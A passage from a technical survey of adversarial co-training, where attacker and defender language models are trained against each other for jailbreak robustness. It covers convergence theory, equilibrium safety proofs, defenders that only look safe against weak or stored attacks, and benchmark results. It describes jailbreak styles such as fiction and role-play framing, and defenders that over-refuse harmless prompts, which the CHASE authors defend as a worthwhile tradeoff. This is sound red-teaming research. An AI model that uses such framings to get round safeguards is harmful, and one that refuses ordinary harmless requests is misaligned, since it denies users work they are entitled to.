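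Their theorem covers continuous-time learning in zero-sum games with an *interior* equilibrium, meaning one in which both players use all their actions some of the time. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This remains true if the regulariser is changed, if the two players use different ones, or if their payoffs are rescaled. Each player's average regret, the usual measure of performance in online learning, still shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* against its best fixed strategy in hindsight. The players' average play approaches equilibrium, but their current strategies keep cycling.

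Regularised learners cycle even though the penalty in the example stopped the cycling, because their regulariser is part of the learning rule rather than the payoff. It shapes how a player turns past payoffs into a strategy but leaves the payoffs unchanged, whereas a penalty in the payoff changes the game. GRPO's clipping is part of the learning rule, and the KL penalty is part of the payoff. Smaller steps alone don't stabilise the example. With η = 0.01, the distance still grows by 5 per cent over 1,000 simultaneous steps, compared with 64 per cent at the larger step size.

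Training moves in discrete steps, which can push players outwards as they cycle. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) showed that under multiplicative weights, play drifts towards the boundary, where some actions have almost no probability, even when the equilibrium uses every action. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) describes the behaviour near the boundary as highly unpredictable in general. An attacker near the boundary would almost stop using some kinds of attack, though only for a while. The 2018 result is relevant to policy gradients because multiplicative weights is the same update as the *natural* policy gradient when the policy is a table of softmax probabilities, as Cen and Chi (2023) point out in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*. The natural policy gradient is a variant that rescales each step by how much it changes the policy.

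Average play approaches equilibrium, and the average policy is easy to compute and deploy when each policy is a small table of probabilities. Cen and Chi call this intractable for neural networks, and averaging the weights of several models doesn't generally give a model that behaves like their average. A developer who releases the last checkpoint needs *last-iterate* convergence, in which the current policies themselves approach equilibrium.

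With neural networks, training can also stop at a point that does not solve the game. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Flokas and Piliouras, 2019) analyses players who control the inputs of a smooth function, whose outputs then enter a bilinear zero-sum game like the one above. This setup is meant to imitate generative adversarial networks, whose players adjust weights but compete through the resulting distributions. Gradient training can cycle here too, or it can stop at a spurious equilibrium, which is not a solution of the underlying game, so a flat training curve is weak evidence that the players have reached a true equilibrium.

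### Convergence with unequal learning rates

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that independent policy gradients do reach an approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum game if one player learns much more slowly than the other. The fast player then stays close to its best response, so the slow player is in effect training against the strongest opponent for its current policy. If we make the defender the slow player and write *D*₁ to *D*_N for its successive versions, the guarantee is

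$$\max_D\min_A J(D;A)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_A J(D_i;A)\Big]\le\epsilon.$$

The inner minimum runs over all attackers in the game, including those that never appeared in training, so the guarantee is far stronger than a good score against the current attacker. But it applies only to the slow player, and only on average over the run. A version picked at random from the run has low expected error, but the last one may be poor.

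The two-number game shows why this guarantee doesn't cover the fast player. Suppose *x* and *y* stay between −½ and ½, so that they still describe probabilities, and the learning rate is 0.1 for the attacker and 0.001 for the defender. The attacker ends up swinging between using only role-play and using only flattery. The defender stays within about 0.05 of the equilibrium, so even the strongest attacker succeeds only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent at the equilibrium. An attacker saved at a random moment could be at either extreme, and a defender prepared for that extreme would do much better against it.

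If the two learning rates were swapped, the guarantee would apply to the attacker instead. This argument suggests that the defender should be the slow learner in safety training. Wen and colleagues reverse these roles in their formulation of MAGIC, where the defender solves the inner problem by finding its best answer to each attack, and the attacker solves the outer problem by anticipating those answers. In practice they give both sides turns of equal length, so neither version of the guarantee applies.

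The theorem makes demanding assumptions. It assumes that the policies are tables with one entry per state and action, that both players sometimes explore at random, and that every round has some chance of ending the game. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in the number of states, but a red-teaming game has a separate state for each possible prompt. The slow player's learning rate scales as ε^10.5 and the fast player's as ε^6, so an error of ε = 0.1 would require rates that differ by a factor of about 32,000, ignoring constants.

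Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, object that unequal learning rates require implicit coordination, because the players must settle which of them learns more slowly. They design a symmetric alternative that converges up to a bias from smoothing the policies. The objection matters much less in co-training, where one developer sets both learning rates, than it does for independent, self-interested players.

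### Convergence with a penalty

Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, guarantee convergence of the last iterate by adding an entropy bonus to each player's payoff. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions, and rewarding it is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model picks every action equally often. With a fixed weight τ on the bonus and a suitable starting point, the current policies approach the equilibrium of the modified game at a geometric rate. To reach the equilibrium of the original game, the paper shrinks τ during training. The error after *k* steps then falls as *k*^(−1/3), so cutting it tenfold takes a thousand times as many steps.

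This proof also assumes tables of probabilities and exact gradients, whereas real training uses sampled gradients. It still requires one player's learning rate to shrink relative to the other's. The starting distribution must give every state some probability, and the penalised equilibrium must give every action at least some fixed positive probability, however small τ becomes. Zeng and colleagues call this last condition restrictive and suspect that it is more a requirement of their proof than of the algorithm.

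Their simulations support the suspicion. In a game with two states and two actions per player, whose equilibrium mixes all the actions, the penalised policies oscillated at first and then converged smoothly after about 10,000 steps. Without the penalty, the current policies never converged, though their running average did. A second game had a deterministic equilibrium, which violates the restrictive condition. The method still converged, and so did gradient training without the penalty, because each player's gradient kept the same sign whatever the opponent did and neither policy reversed direction.

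Cen and Chi survey a simpler result for games with a single state. A fixed penalty alone is enough for last-iterate convergence if the learning rate is small relative to the penalty, the same kind of condition as in the two-number game. This condition can't be used to choose a safe setting for GRPO, because the theorem's learning rate acts directly on the policy, while GRPO's acts on billions of weights. But the theory gives a reason to expect less damping in a system like MAGIC, which sets its KL coefficient to zero.

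A fixed penalty changes the game's value, and for an entropy penalty the known bound on that change is too loose to be useful for language models. Zeng and colleagues bound it by τ times the logarithm of the number of actions. If an action is a reply of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the logarithm is about 11,500, and τ would have to be below 0.0001 to keep the bound under 1. With a KL penalty towards a capable reference model, the change depends on how far that model is from an equilibrium policy, and could be much smaller. A good starting model can therefore reduce the change in the game's value as well as speed up training.

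All these guarantees are for zero-sum games. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proves that one algorithm converges both in zero-sum games and in games where all players share one reward. AdvGame, AdvGRPO and GPT-Red fall between these two cases. Results for general-sum games are mostly weaker, and Daskalakis and colleagues cite a class of such games in which independent policy gradients can fail to converge even locally.

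### Instability in a linear system

Control engineers used adversarial training before language-model developers did, and their simplest case gives a clean test of it. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, study a system whose next state is a linear function of its current state, a controller's action and an adversary's disturbance. The controller tries to minimize a quadratic cost, and the adversary tries to raise it but is penalized for large disturbances. Every point where both gradients vanish is a Nash equilibrium, and Zhang and colleagues use exact gradients, so neither bad local optima nor sampling noise can explain a failure.

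One of their examples has a single state variable. The controller's action is *K* times the state and the adversary's is *L* times the state, so each round multiplies the state by 2.7 + 0.45*K* + 0.15*L*. The state shrinks toward zero if this factor is between −1 and 1, and otherwise it grows or fails to settle. The equilibrium is at about *K* = −5.50 and *L* = 0.88.

Suppose the controller starts at *K* = −4.6. With no adversary, the factor is 0.63 and the system is comfortably stable. But when the adversary trains against this controller, *L* increases until the system becomes unstable, and the adversary's problem has no finite solution. A controller that works well without an adversary can therefore be too weak a starting point for adversarial training.

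Training can also fail from a better starting point, even when each side optimises correctly against a fixed opponent. At *K* = −6.6, the controller can withstand the worst disturbance, and 100 adversary steps converge to *L* = −2.56. If the controller then trains for long enough against that fixed adversary, it adapts so closely to this one disturbance that it moves into the unstable region itself.

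Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a different schedule, the controller stays robust throughout training and converges to the equilibrium. Training starts with a controller that can withstand the worst disturbance. The adversary then trains to completion, the controller takes one small step, and the process repeats. As in the theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues, the protected player, here the controller, is the slower one.

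The numerical blow-up doesn't carry over to language models, because a judge's scores are bounded and so even a bad defender's loss can't grow to infinity. The dependence on starting points and turn lengths is more likely to carry over, since it appears even in this problem, which is far easier than training a network.

### Safety at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues' theorem describes how a Self-RedTeam defender would behave if training did reach an equilibrium. The reward *r* lies between −1 and 1, where an unsafe answer scores −1 and any safe answer scores zero or more. The defender maximises the average of *r* and the attacker minimises it. Under the theorem, the defender's answer to *every* prompt scores at least zero at any Nash equilibrium.

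The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose there is some prompt to which the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer.
2. An attacker that sent only this prompt would hold the defender's average reward to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the equilibrium value is −1.
3. A defender that refuses everything is always safe and scores at least zero against any attacker.
4. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching to blanket refusal, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

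Liu and colleagues assume that a bare refusal scores exactly zero because it is safe but unhelpful. Blanket refusal therefore meets the theorem's bound on every prompt, and it can even be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only harmful prompts to which no answer scores above zero. A defender that refuses everything can't improve against this attacker, and the attacker can't push the defender's score below zero by changing its prompts. The theorem thus rules out unsafe defenders but not useless ones, which Self-RedTeam has to rely on its benign seeds and refusal reward to exclude.

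The proof also assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, while a language model samples its replies. Suppose there is a prompt the attacker never sends, and the defender would give it an excellent safe answer half the time, scoring 1, and an unsafe answer the other half, scoring −1. The average score is zero. If the equilibrium value is also zero, the attacker gains nothing by switching to this prompt, and the defender loses nothing because the prompt is never sent. The pair is therefore still a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would answer that prompt unsafely half the time. Wen and colleagues raise this limitation when they describe the Self-RedTeam guarantee as safety only in expectation.

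In an appendix, Liu and colleagues describe the theorem as a property of an equilibrium and "not a guarantee of convergence to one". They also argue that it still applies when the format and faithfulness terms are treated as hard constraints. Training uses soft penalties instead, which approximate those constraints more closely as the penalties get heavier.

This is a reasonable way to handle a formatting rule, but it creates a problem in the proof. One of their constraints is that the defender must not refuse benign requests. Step 3 compares the equilibrium defender with one that refuses everything, which the constraint forbids, so the theorem does not carry over word for word as they claim. A repaired proof could use a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones safely, but it would also have to assume that the defender can tell the two apart from the prompt alone.

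Liu and colleagues cite two results as evidence that training approaches the safe region. The defender's harmlessness win rate settles near 100 per cent, and its scores on outside benchmarks improve. The benchmark results are the better evidence, because a weak attacker would also produce a win rate near 100 per cent.

### Equilibria in MAGIC and AdvGame

Wen and colleagues use a stricter kind of equilibrium to cover prompts the attacker never sends. In a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium of a game played in sequence, the second player must respond as well as possible to every move the first player could make, including those it never makes. For MAGIC, this means the defender must give a best answer to every possible prompt, and the attacker must account for those answers when choosing its prompts.

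The safety theorem assumes that every prompt has at least one fallback answer, such as a refusal, with a reward of zero or more. At a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every answer the defender gives with positive probability then has a reward of at least zero. If an answer had a negative reward, the defender could do better by moving that answer's probability to the fallback.

The theorem is stronger because its premise is stronger. The proof requires only that the defender answer every prompt optimally, and it doesn't depend on the attacker. So the theorem comes close to restating its premise: a defender that maximises a reward for safety on every prompt is safe on every prompt. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding such an equilibrium is generally intractable for language models and present alternating GRPO as an approximation. But GRPO trains only on the prompts the attacker sends, while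 the equilibrium is defined over all prompts.

Paulus and colleagues make no claim of guaranteed safety for AdvGame. They argue that their game has exactly one equilibrium, using the KL penalties on both players. Treat the defender as a table with a separate row for each prompt. Each row is then its own optimisation problem, and the KL penalty makes it strongly concave, so it has a single best solution. The attacker's problem, given that defender, splits up by seed in the same way. For a known reward *R* and penalty weight β, the best row has a standard closed form:

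$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Under this formula, the equilibrium defender has a nonzero probability of giving any answer that the reference model might give. Suppose the reference model answers 60 per cent of role-play attacks harmfully, and that harmful and safe answers score −1 and +1. With β = 1, the equilibrium defender still answers about 17 per cent of them harmfully. This falls to 2.7 per cent with β = 0.5, and to about three in a billion with β = 0.1. The penalty that makes the equilibrium unique therefore also determines how safe the defender is at that equilibrium.

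The argument also has a gap. Paulus and colleagues write the optimal defender as a function of the prompt, the seed and the seed's class (harmful or benign), but the defender sees only the prompt. When a prompt could come from either class of seed, the defender's problem depends on the attacker, as it does with MAGIC's refusal reward, so the claim of a single equilibrium needs a different proof.

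### What the attacker contributes

Apart from that complication, the arguments for MAGIC and AdvGame rely on each prompt having a best answer, whoever sent it. A defender with a separate table row for each prompt could learn all those answers from any attacker that sent every prompt often enough. Its gradient on a given prompt would always point the same way, as in the second simulation by Zeng and colleagues, so nothing would drive it to cycle. The cycling theorem of Mertikopoulos and colleagues would not apply either, because a defender that always gives the one best answer is not at an interior equilibrium.

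In this idealised game, the attacker's skill doesn't affect where the defender ends up. In practice it does, partly because of coverage. A Self-RedTeam run rewrites about 13,000 seeds. If a dangerous kind of prompt makes up one in 100,000 of the attacker's outputs, the defender has only about a 12 per cent chance of meeting it even once. An attacker trained to find failures makes such prompts common enough to learn from. The equilibrium theorems don't measure this benefit, because a tiny probability counts as coverage just as a large one does.

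Shared parameters are another reason. The defender in the two-number game cycles because a single number governs its response to both styles of attack. If it could set each response separately, it would always resist both, and the attacker's mix would not matter. Real defenders are somewhere in between, so how much they cycle depends on how much learning to resist one attack weakens resistance to another. None of these theorems covers that effect, so it has to be measured.

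The attacker also matters when the reward depends on an intent that the prompt does not reveal. The section on blanket refusal covers this case.

Training may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists and is safe. The two-number game has exactly one equilibrium, and simultaneous gradient steps move away from it unless they start there. None of the convergence theorems above covers two language models trained on sampled text for a few hundred steps.

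The Self-RedTeam proof extends to approximate equilibria, in which neither player could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. Refusing every prompt scores at least zero, so the defender's average reward must be at least −ε. The attacker could lower this by at most another ε by sending only the defender's worst prompt, so the average reward on every prompt is at least −2ε. If safe answers score zero, the defender gives harmful answers to any one prompt at most 2ε of the time, or 10 per cent for ε = 0.05.

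To use this bound, a developer has to know how much the best possible attacker could gain against the finished defender. Freezing the defender and training a new attacker against it gives only a lower limit on that gain, which may be far below the true value if the new attacker is weak.

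## Weak attackers and defenders that only look safe

A high training reward may reflect a weak attacker rather than a robust defender. Against a weak attacker, the defender can earn full reward by recognising a few kinds of attack, and once those attacks stop working it has very little left to learn from.

### Learning the marks of an attack

Suppose an attacker always hides harmful requests inside plots for crime novels, while the benign requests in training arrive in plain language. A defender can win every round either by refusing anything about a novel or by working out what each request is for. The judge scores both policies the same, so training can settle on whichever is easier to learn.

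Benign seeds block this shortcut only if they are disguised in the same way as harmful ones. In Self-RedTeam and AdvGame, the attacker rewrites benign seeds too. In AdvGRPO, benign requests go straight to the defender, so elaborate framing is a sign of harm. The results of Bullwinkel and colleagues fit that pattern. After training against the 14-billion-parameter attacker, their defender's compliance on WildJailbreak's benign prompts, which are written to resemble jailbreaks, fell from 99.2 to 88.8 per cent. On XSTest, which uses harmless questions that sound dangerous, compliance fell only from 95.6 to 93.6 per cent.

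The shortcut is much plainer in *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), which used GRPO to train an attacker against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without showing it any known jailbreaks, then trained a defender on the rewrites that had worked. The benign training examples were everyday instructions, and the trained defender refused none of 100 more of them. But it answered only 44.4 per cent of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. It answered 96 per cent of the questions about the privacy of public figures, 16 per cent of those about the privacy of fictional characters, and 8 per cent of those set in a safe context such as a game or a story. For the same starting model, Liu and colleagues measured 92.4 per cent compliance on XSTest and Paulus and colleagues 84.4 per cent, though the graders differed.

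Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this as a worthwhile tradeoff because most jailbreaks in circulation rely on fiction or role-play. That is a fair argument about current attacks, but it is less reassuring about attacks with no fictional framing. After training, attacks that translated harmful requests into less widely spoken languages worked slightly better on one of the paper's two benchmarks and slightly worse on the other.

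Image classifiers provided an early and cleaner case. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained classifiers on pictures altered by a fast attack that takes a single gradient step, then tested them with a stronger attack that takes many small steps. Accuracy under the stronger attack could improve for many passes through the data and then suddenly drop to almost zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack stayed high. Training had weakened the single-step attack by changing the classifier so that one step no longer found the damaging alteration, even though it still existed.

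Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. They started each attack from a random point, regularly tested the classifier against the stronger attack on a few pictures, and stopped training if its accuracy fell. With these precautions, the faster method came close to the results of the slower one. Later in 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that a random start doesn't reliably prevent the collapse when larger alterations are allowed, and proposed a penalty that keeps the classifier's gradients consistent around each picture.

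AdvGRPO also stops early. Bullwinkel and colleagues keep the version of the defender from when the attack reward levels off, because further training could overfit it to the attacker's narrow range of strategies. But they choose that point using the training attacker, so a defender that had already learned a shortcut would pass their check. The image researchers used a stronger attacker to decide when to stop.

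### When the training signal runs out

Let *p* be the probability that the defender answers one particular attack harmfully, and suppose the judge gives only two scores, one for safe answers and one for harmful ones. GRPO compares *G* answers to the same attack, and it can learn from them only if they include both outcomes. The chance of that is

$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G.$$

MAGIC compares four answers and single-turn AdvGRPO compares eight:

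| Chance of a harmful answer | Groups with a gradient, *G* = 4 | Groups with a gradient, *G* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% |
| 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

In a batch of 32 attacks with eight answers each, about 27 groups would produce a gradient at *p* = 20 per cent, but only two or three would at 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, a group would need 69 answers to have an even chance of producing a gradient.

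GRPO's normalisation partly offsets this loss. When one answer in eight is harmful, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and each safe answer gets +0.38, so a rare failure causes a large correction when sampled. But the expected update is still about 13 times smaller when 1 per cent of answers are harmful than when 20 per cent are, assuming a single number sets the defender's log-odds of a harmful answer.

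A fading gradient is harmless if the defender really is safe, since it then has little left to learn. But *p* describes only the current attacker's prompts, so a defender that almost never fails against a weak attacker stops improving, even if it would do badly against a stronger one.

The average attack success rate can also hide the loss of gradient. If every attack works 20 per cent of the time, 83 per cent of groups of eight produce a gradient. No group does if one attack in five always works and the others always fail, even though the average is still 20 per cent.

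A weak attacker has the same difficulty. If all its attacks on a seed fail, they get the same win-or-lose reward no matter how close each came to succeeding, so the attacker has trouble improving. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that when both models start untrained, the defender comes to dominate. They attribute this to deflecting a weak attack being easier than inventing a new one. AdvGRPO's separate score for the attacker's prompt still varies when every attack fails, but it teaches the attacker to write well-formed prompts rather than effective ones.

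AdvGRPO's judge gives graded scores, so the two-score formula is an idealisation. The judge rates an answer from 0 to 10 for how well it matches the harmful request (*a*), how harmful it is (*c*) and how detailed it is (*d*), and combines the ratings as *a*(*c* + *d*)/200. The defender's safety reward is one minus the result. Complete refusals tend to tie at a reward of 1. If seven answers tie and the eighth gets 0.995, the smallest possible deduction, group normalisation still gives the eighth about −2.65, the same as it would give a completely harmful answer. Graded scores can therefore produce a signal that is mostly judge noise where there would otherwise be no signal.

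Ties affect other update rules less. Self-RedTeam normalises over the whole batch. If one answer in 100 is harmful and we count only the win-or-lose reward, that answer gets an advantage of about −9.9 and the rest get +0.1. AdvGame's judge has to choose between two answers even when both are safe, so the defender always gets an update. But when both answers deflect the request, the defender learns which deflection is better but little about avoiding harm.

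### Fixed attackers against trained ones

If these arguments are right, a defender should do better on unfamiliar attacks when its attacker is learning too. Liu and colleagues tested this with a "Defender-Only" version of Self-RedTeam, which uses the same reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. This version quickly became almost perfectly harmless on those attacks and scored higher than self-play on correct refusals. On outside benchmarks, however, self-play mostly did better.

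Paulus and colleagues ran a similar comparison with AdvGame. Their "fixed" attacker learned to produce correctly formatted output but got no reward for breaking the defender. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better for the defender. The Self-RedTeam rows are for a 14-billion-parameter model and the AdvGame rows for a 7-billion-parameter one. The two groups used different graders, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

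| System and test | Before training | Fixed attacks or attacker | Learning attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 51.4 | 27.2 |
| Self-RedTeam with added supervised training, WildJailbreak | 74.2 | 50.5 | 37.2 |
| Self-RedTeam with added supervised training, "Do Anything Now" | 21.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 |
| AdvGame, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 16.6 | 8.5 |
| AdvGame, "Do Anything Now" | 36.3 | 15.0 | 10.3 |
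| AdvGame, HarmBench | 31.6 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

The supervised training in the second and third rows mixes in the starting model's own answers to preserve its conversational ability. This training narrows self-play's lead on WildJailbreak from 24 points to 13 and removes the lead on the "Do Anything Now" prompts.

Training against a fixed opponent helped much more in AdvGame than in Self-RedTeam. On WildJailbreak, it accounts for 87 per cent of AdvGame's total improvement but only about half of Self-RedTeam's in the first row. One likely reason is that AdvGame's fixed attacker still writes new prompts for every seed, while Self-RedTeam's Defender-Only model trains on a set of prompts collected beforehand. New prompts from a mediocre attacker may improve a defender more than a static list does. Nobody has tested this directly, and the two systems also differ in their update rules and judges.

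Neither paper reports how much these scores vary across random seeds. We can estimate the variation roughly from AdvGRPO, whose full recipe had a standard deviation of 5.4 points on WildJailbreak with the same 7-billion-parameter starting model as AdvGame. With that much variation, two single runs would typically differ by 7.6 points by chance alone. AdvGame's 8.1-point gain from a learning attacker could therefore be due to chance, and its 0.4-point gain on HarmBench almost certainly is. Self-RedTeam's 24-point gap is about three times the typical chance difference, so it is hard to explain by chance. The 13-point gap after supervised training could more easily be due to chance.

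The changing supply of prompts may not explain the whole gap in the Self-RedTeam comparison. Self-play also trains the defender's weights to write attacks, which might help the defender recognize them.

A learning attacker changes during training and usually gets stronger, so comparing it with a fixed attacker mixes the two effects. *CHASE* comes closer to isolating the effect of attack quality. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained one defender on their attacker's collected rewrites and another on attacks from PAIR, an existing automated method, and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. They scored both with StrongREJECT, which gives a refusal zero and otherwise rates how specific and convincing the harmful answer is. Averaged over five families of attack, the score fell by 43.2 per cent for the defender trained on their attacker's rewrites and by 28.6 per cent for the one trained on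 PAIR. The latter improved sharply on PAIR attacks and much less on the other families.

Both defenders in that experiment trained on fixed collections of attacks, so the difference between them comes from which attacks the collections contain, not from an attacker that changes during training. However, the experiment used one base model, and Markasserithodi and colleagues report no repeat runs.

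GPT-Red's controlled experiments, described earlier, include an intermediate case, a frozen attacker that could query the defender and adapt within each attempt but carried nothing over to the next. For the same number of queries, revising drafts in sequence broke the defender more often than sending independent attempts. Training against a learning attacker still produced a more robust defender than training against this frozen one. Wallace and colleagues plot the curves without error bars or repeat runs, so the ranking is informative but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

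### Pre-training and the size of the attacker

A language model that hasn't been trained to attack is poor at it, even when it doesn't refuse. In tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model with a strategy prompt broke GPT-4.1 on 23.3 per cent of held-out AdvBench requests, using one message each. A version of the same model with its refusals trained away succeeded on 22.5 per cent. After 200 steps of attacker training, the success rate was 79.1 per cent. Paulus and colleagues removed refusals from their Llama attacker, which made it attempt attacks, but it probably wasn't skilled at them to begin with.

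To find out whether that skill matters for the defender, Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped the attacker's pre-training and ran co-training with three seeds. The figures are attack success rates in per cent, with standard deviations:

| Test | With attacker pre-training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 7.1 ± 1.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 32.1 ± 16.9 |
| "Do Anything Now" | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 29.4 ± 6.0 |
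| WildGuardTest | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

The defender did worse on every test without pre-training, and Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the attacker's strength has a significant effect on the defender's robustness. But every difference is within seed noise. The largest gap, 10.3 points on WildJailbreak, is about one standard error. The clearest result, on HarmBench, is about two standard errors, but a conventional test with three runs on each side would require about 2.8. The four tests are also not independent, because they all score the same few models. With so few runs, the threefold increase in spread on WildJailbreak could be chance too.

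The evidence on attacker size is weaker. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the defender 31.7 per cent of the time when it was co-trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and 21.2 per cent of the time with a 14-billion-parameter attacker. Each figure comes from one run, and the gap of 10.5 points is only 1.4 times the yardstick of 7.6. Part of the gain may also come from greater caution, since the defender complied with 95.6 per cent of WildJailbreak's benign prompts with the smaller attacker and 88.8 per cent with the larger. The two attackers also differed less in skill than in size. Before co-training, the smaller broke GPT-4.1 on 72.5 per cent of the AdvBench requests and the larger on 79.1 per cent.

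An attacker can also be weak on the benign side of the game, where it is trained to provoke needless refusals. If it rarely makes an innocent request look suspicious, the defender gets little practice at answering such requests. Paulus and colleagues suggest that this explains why AdvGame training cut compliance on WildJailbreak's benign prompts from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent for Llama, but only from 100 to 94.4 per cent for Qwen, whose attacker they consider more capable. They point to a similar drop, to 72.8 per cent, when they trained Llama with Self-RedTeam's code.

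That second comparison is weaker than it looks. Liu and colleagues report 93.6 per cent for their Self-RedTeam version of the same Llama model, and 52.8 per cent without the private reasoning step. A Llama attacker's limited range can't by itself explain such different results, so the training recipe must matter too.

### Why static tests overstate safety

A benchmark of stored attacks can mislead a developer in the same way as a weak training attacker. It estimates *J*(*D*; *A*) only for the attacker *A* that wrote the prompts. A real attacker can study the finished defender and choose the attack that works best, so the relevant quantity is the minimum of *J*(*D*; *A*) over all attackers. Apart from sampling error, that minimum can't be higher than the benchmark's estimate.

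In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. A near-zero success rate on stored attacks was therefore almost no guide to how these defences would perform against an attacker who adapts.

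The co-trained defenders have held up better than that, but they still do worse on adaptive tests than on fixed ones. HarmBench's stored adversarial prompts succeeded against AdvGame's Qwen defender 4.7 per cent of the time. When Paulus and colleagues ran automated attacks directly against it, the two methods that write readable prompts succeeded 7.2 and 10.0 per cent of the time, and a method that uses the model's own gradients succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time. The gradient method's prompts are not readable text, which is the only kind the defender had trained on.

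Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges and is similarly limited in longer conversations. Liu and colleagues report that training the 7-billion-parameter model reduced attack success on HarmBench's stored adversarial prompts from 27.8 to 16.1 per cent. Against an adaptive attacker that works over several turns, attack success fell only from 88 to 80 per cent.

Co-training doesn't remove the need for a fresh opponent. The Go program KataGo became superhuman by playing against itself, so it always had a strong opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze KataGo and trained adversaries to beat it. The adversaries won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs could beat them. General playing strength turned out to be different from the ability to expose a particular flaw. KataGo's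 training opponents were copies of itself, so they had the same flaw.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by testing training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original one, so the programs had learned to handle particular examples of the attack but not the general idea behind it.

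The equivalent for a language model is the frozen-defender test described earlier, preferably with an attacker built from a different starting model. The published tests of GPT-5.6 are weaker than this. Wallace and colleagues report that it resisted every attack in a set written by human red-teamers in 2025, but those attacks could not adapt to a later model. GPT-Red, which could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time in a replica of the same competition. That test was much harder, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

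### When the attacker is too strong

The formula for usable groups gives the same value for *p* and 1 − *p*. A defender that fails 99 per cent of the time therefore loses as much signal as one that fails 1 per cent of the time.

Markasserithodi and colleagues ran into this because they trained the defender on attacks that had already worked. They used two sets of about 800 prompts: plain harmful requests, which the base model already refused, and the attacker's rewrites, which it complied with. Harmful compliance scored zero, and any refusal scored at least 0.55, with up to 0.45 more for quality. On the rewrites, most groups tied at zero. On the plain requests, nearly every answer was a refusal, so differences in reward reflected how well the defender refused rather than whether it refused.

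GRPO still raised the defender's refusal rate on the rewrites from zero to 48 per cent, presumably because an occasional refusal appeared in a group and received a large positive advantage. To make refusal reliable, Markasserithodi and colleagues sampled many answers to each rewrite at a high temperature, which makes unusual outputs more likely, and trained the defender to imitate the best refusal. If no sample was a refusal, another language model wrote one. Imitation needs only one good answer per prompt and no differences in reward within a group, so it works where GRPO stalls. However, it can tie the defender more closely to the style of the chosen refusals, and the benign examples mixed into this stage did not prevent the over-refusal on fiction described above.

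Starting with a strong attacker doesn't always cause a stall. AdvGRPO pairs a pre-trained attacker with an untrained defender, and the defender recovers. Before training, the defender gave harmful answers to 85.9 per cent of WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts. If the training attacks were about as effective, and each attack were equally likely to succeed, around 70 per cent of groups of eight answers would include both harmful and harmless ones. The judge's graded scores also help, because they can rank a partly harmful answer above a fully harmful one.

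A curriculum has to keep the attacker's success rate between these extremes. With groups of eight answers, at least half the groups carry a gradient when the chance of a harmful answer is between about 8 and 92 per cent. Pre-training the attacker raises that chance when the defender would win too easily, and easier attacks lower it when the defender is losing every round. Training on weaker attacks can also help a defender resist stronger ones. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out whole datasets and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6's robustness rose above 50 per cent on all these tests and reached 89 per cent on the best. GPT-Red wrote both halves, so the stronger attacks may have shared much of their style with the weaker ones.

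Training in repeated rounds also adjusts the difficulty, because each new attacker starts against the defender from the previous round. In *CHASE*, the average reduction in harm score grew from 43.2 per cent after one round to 76.0 per cent after three, and each round added less than the one before.

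## Narrow attackers and forgetful defenders

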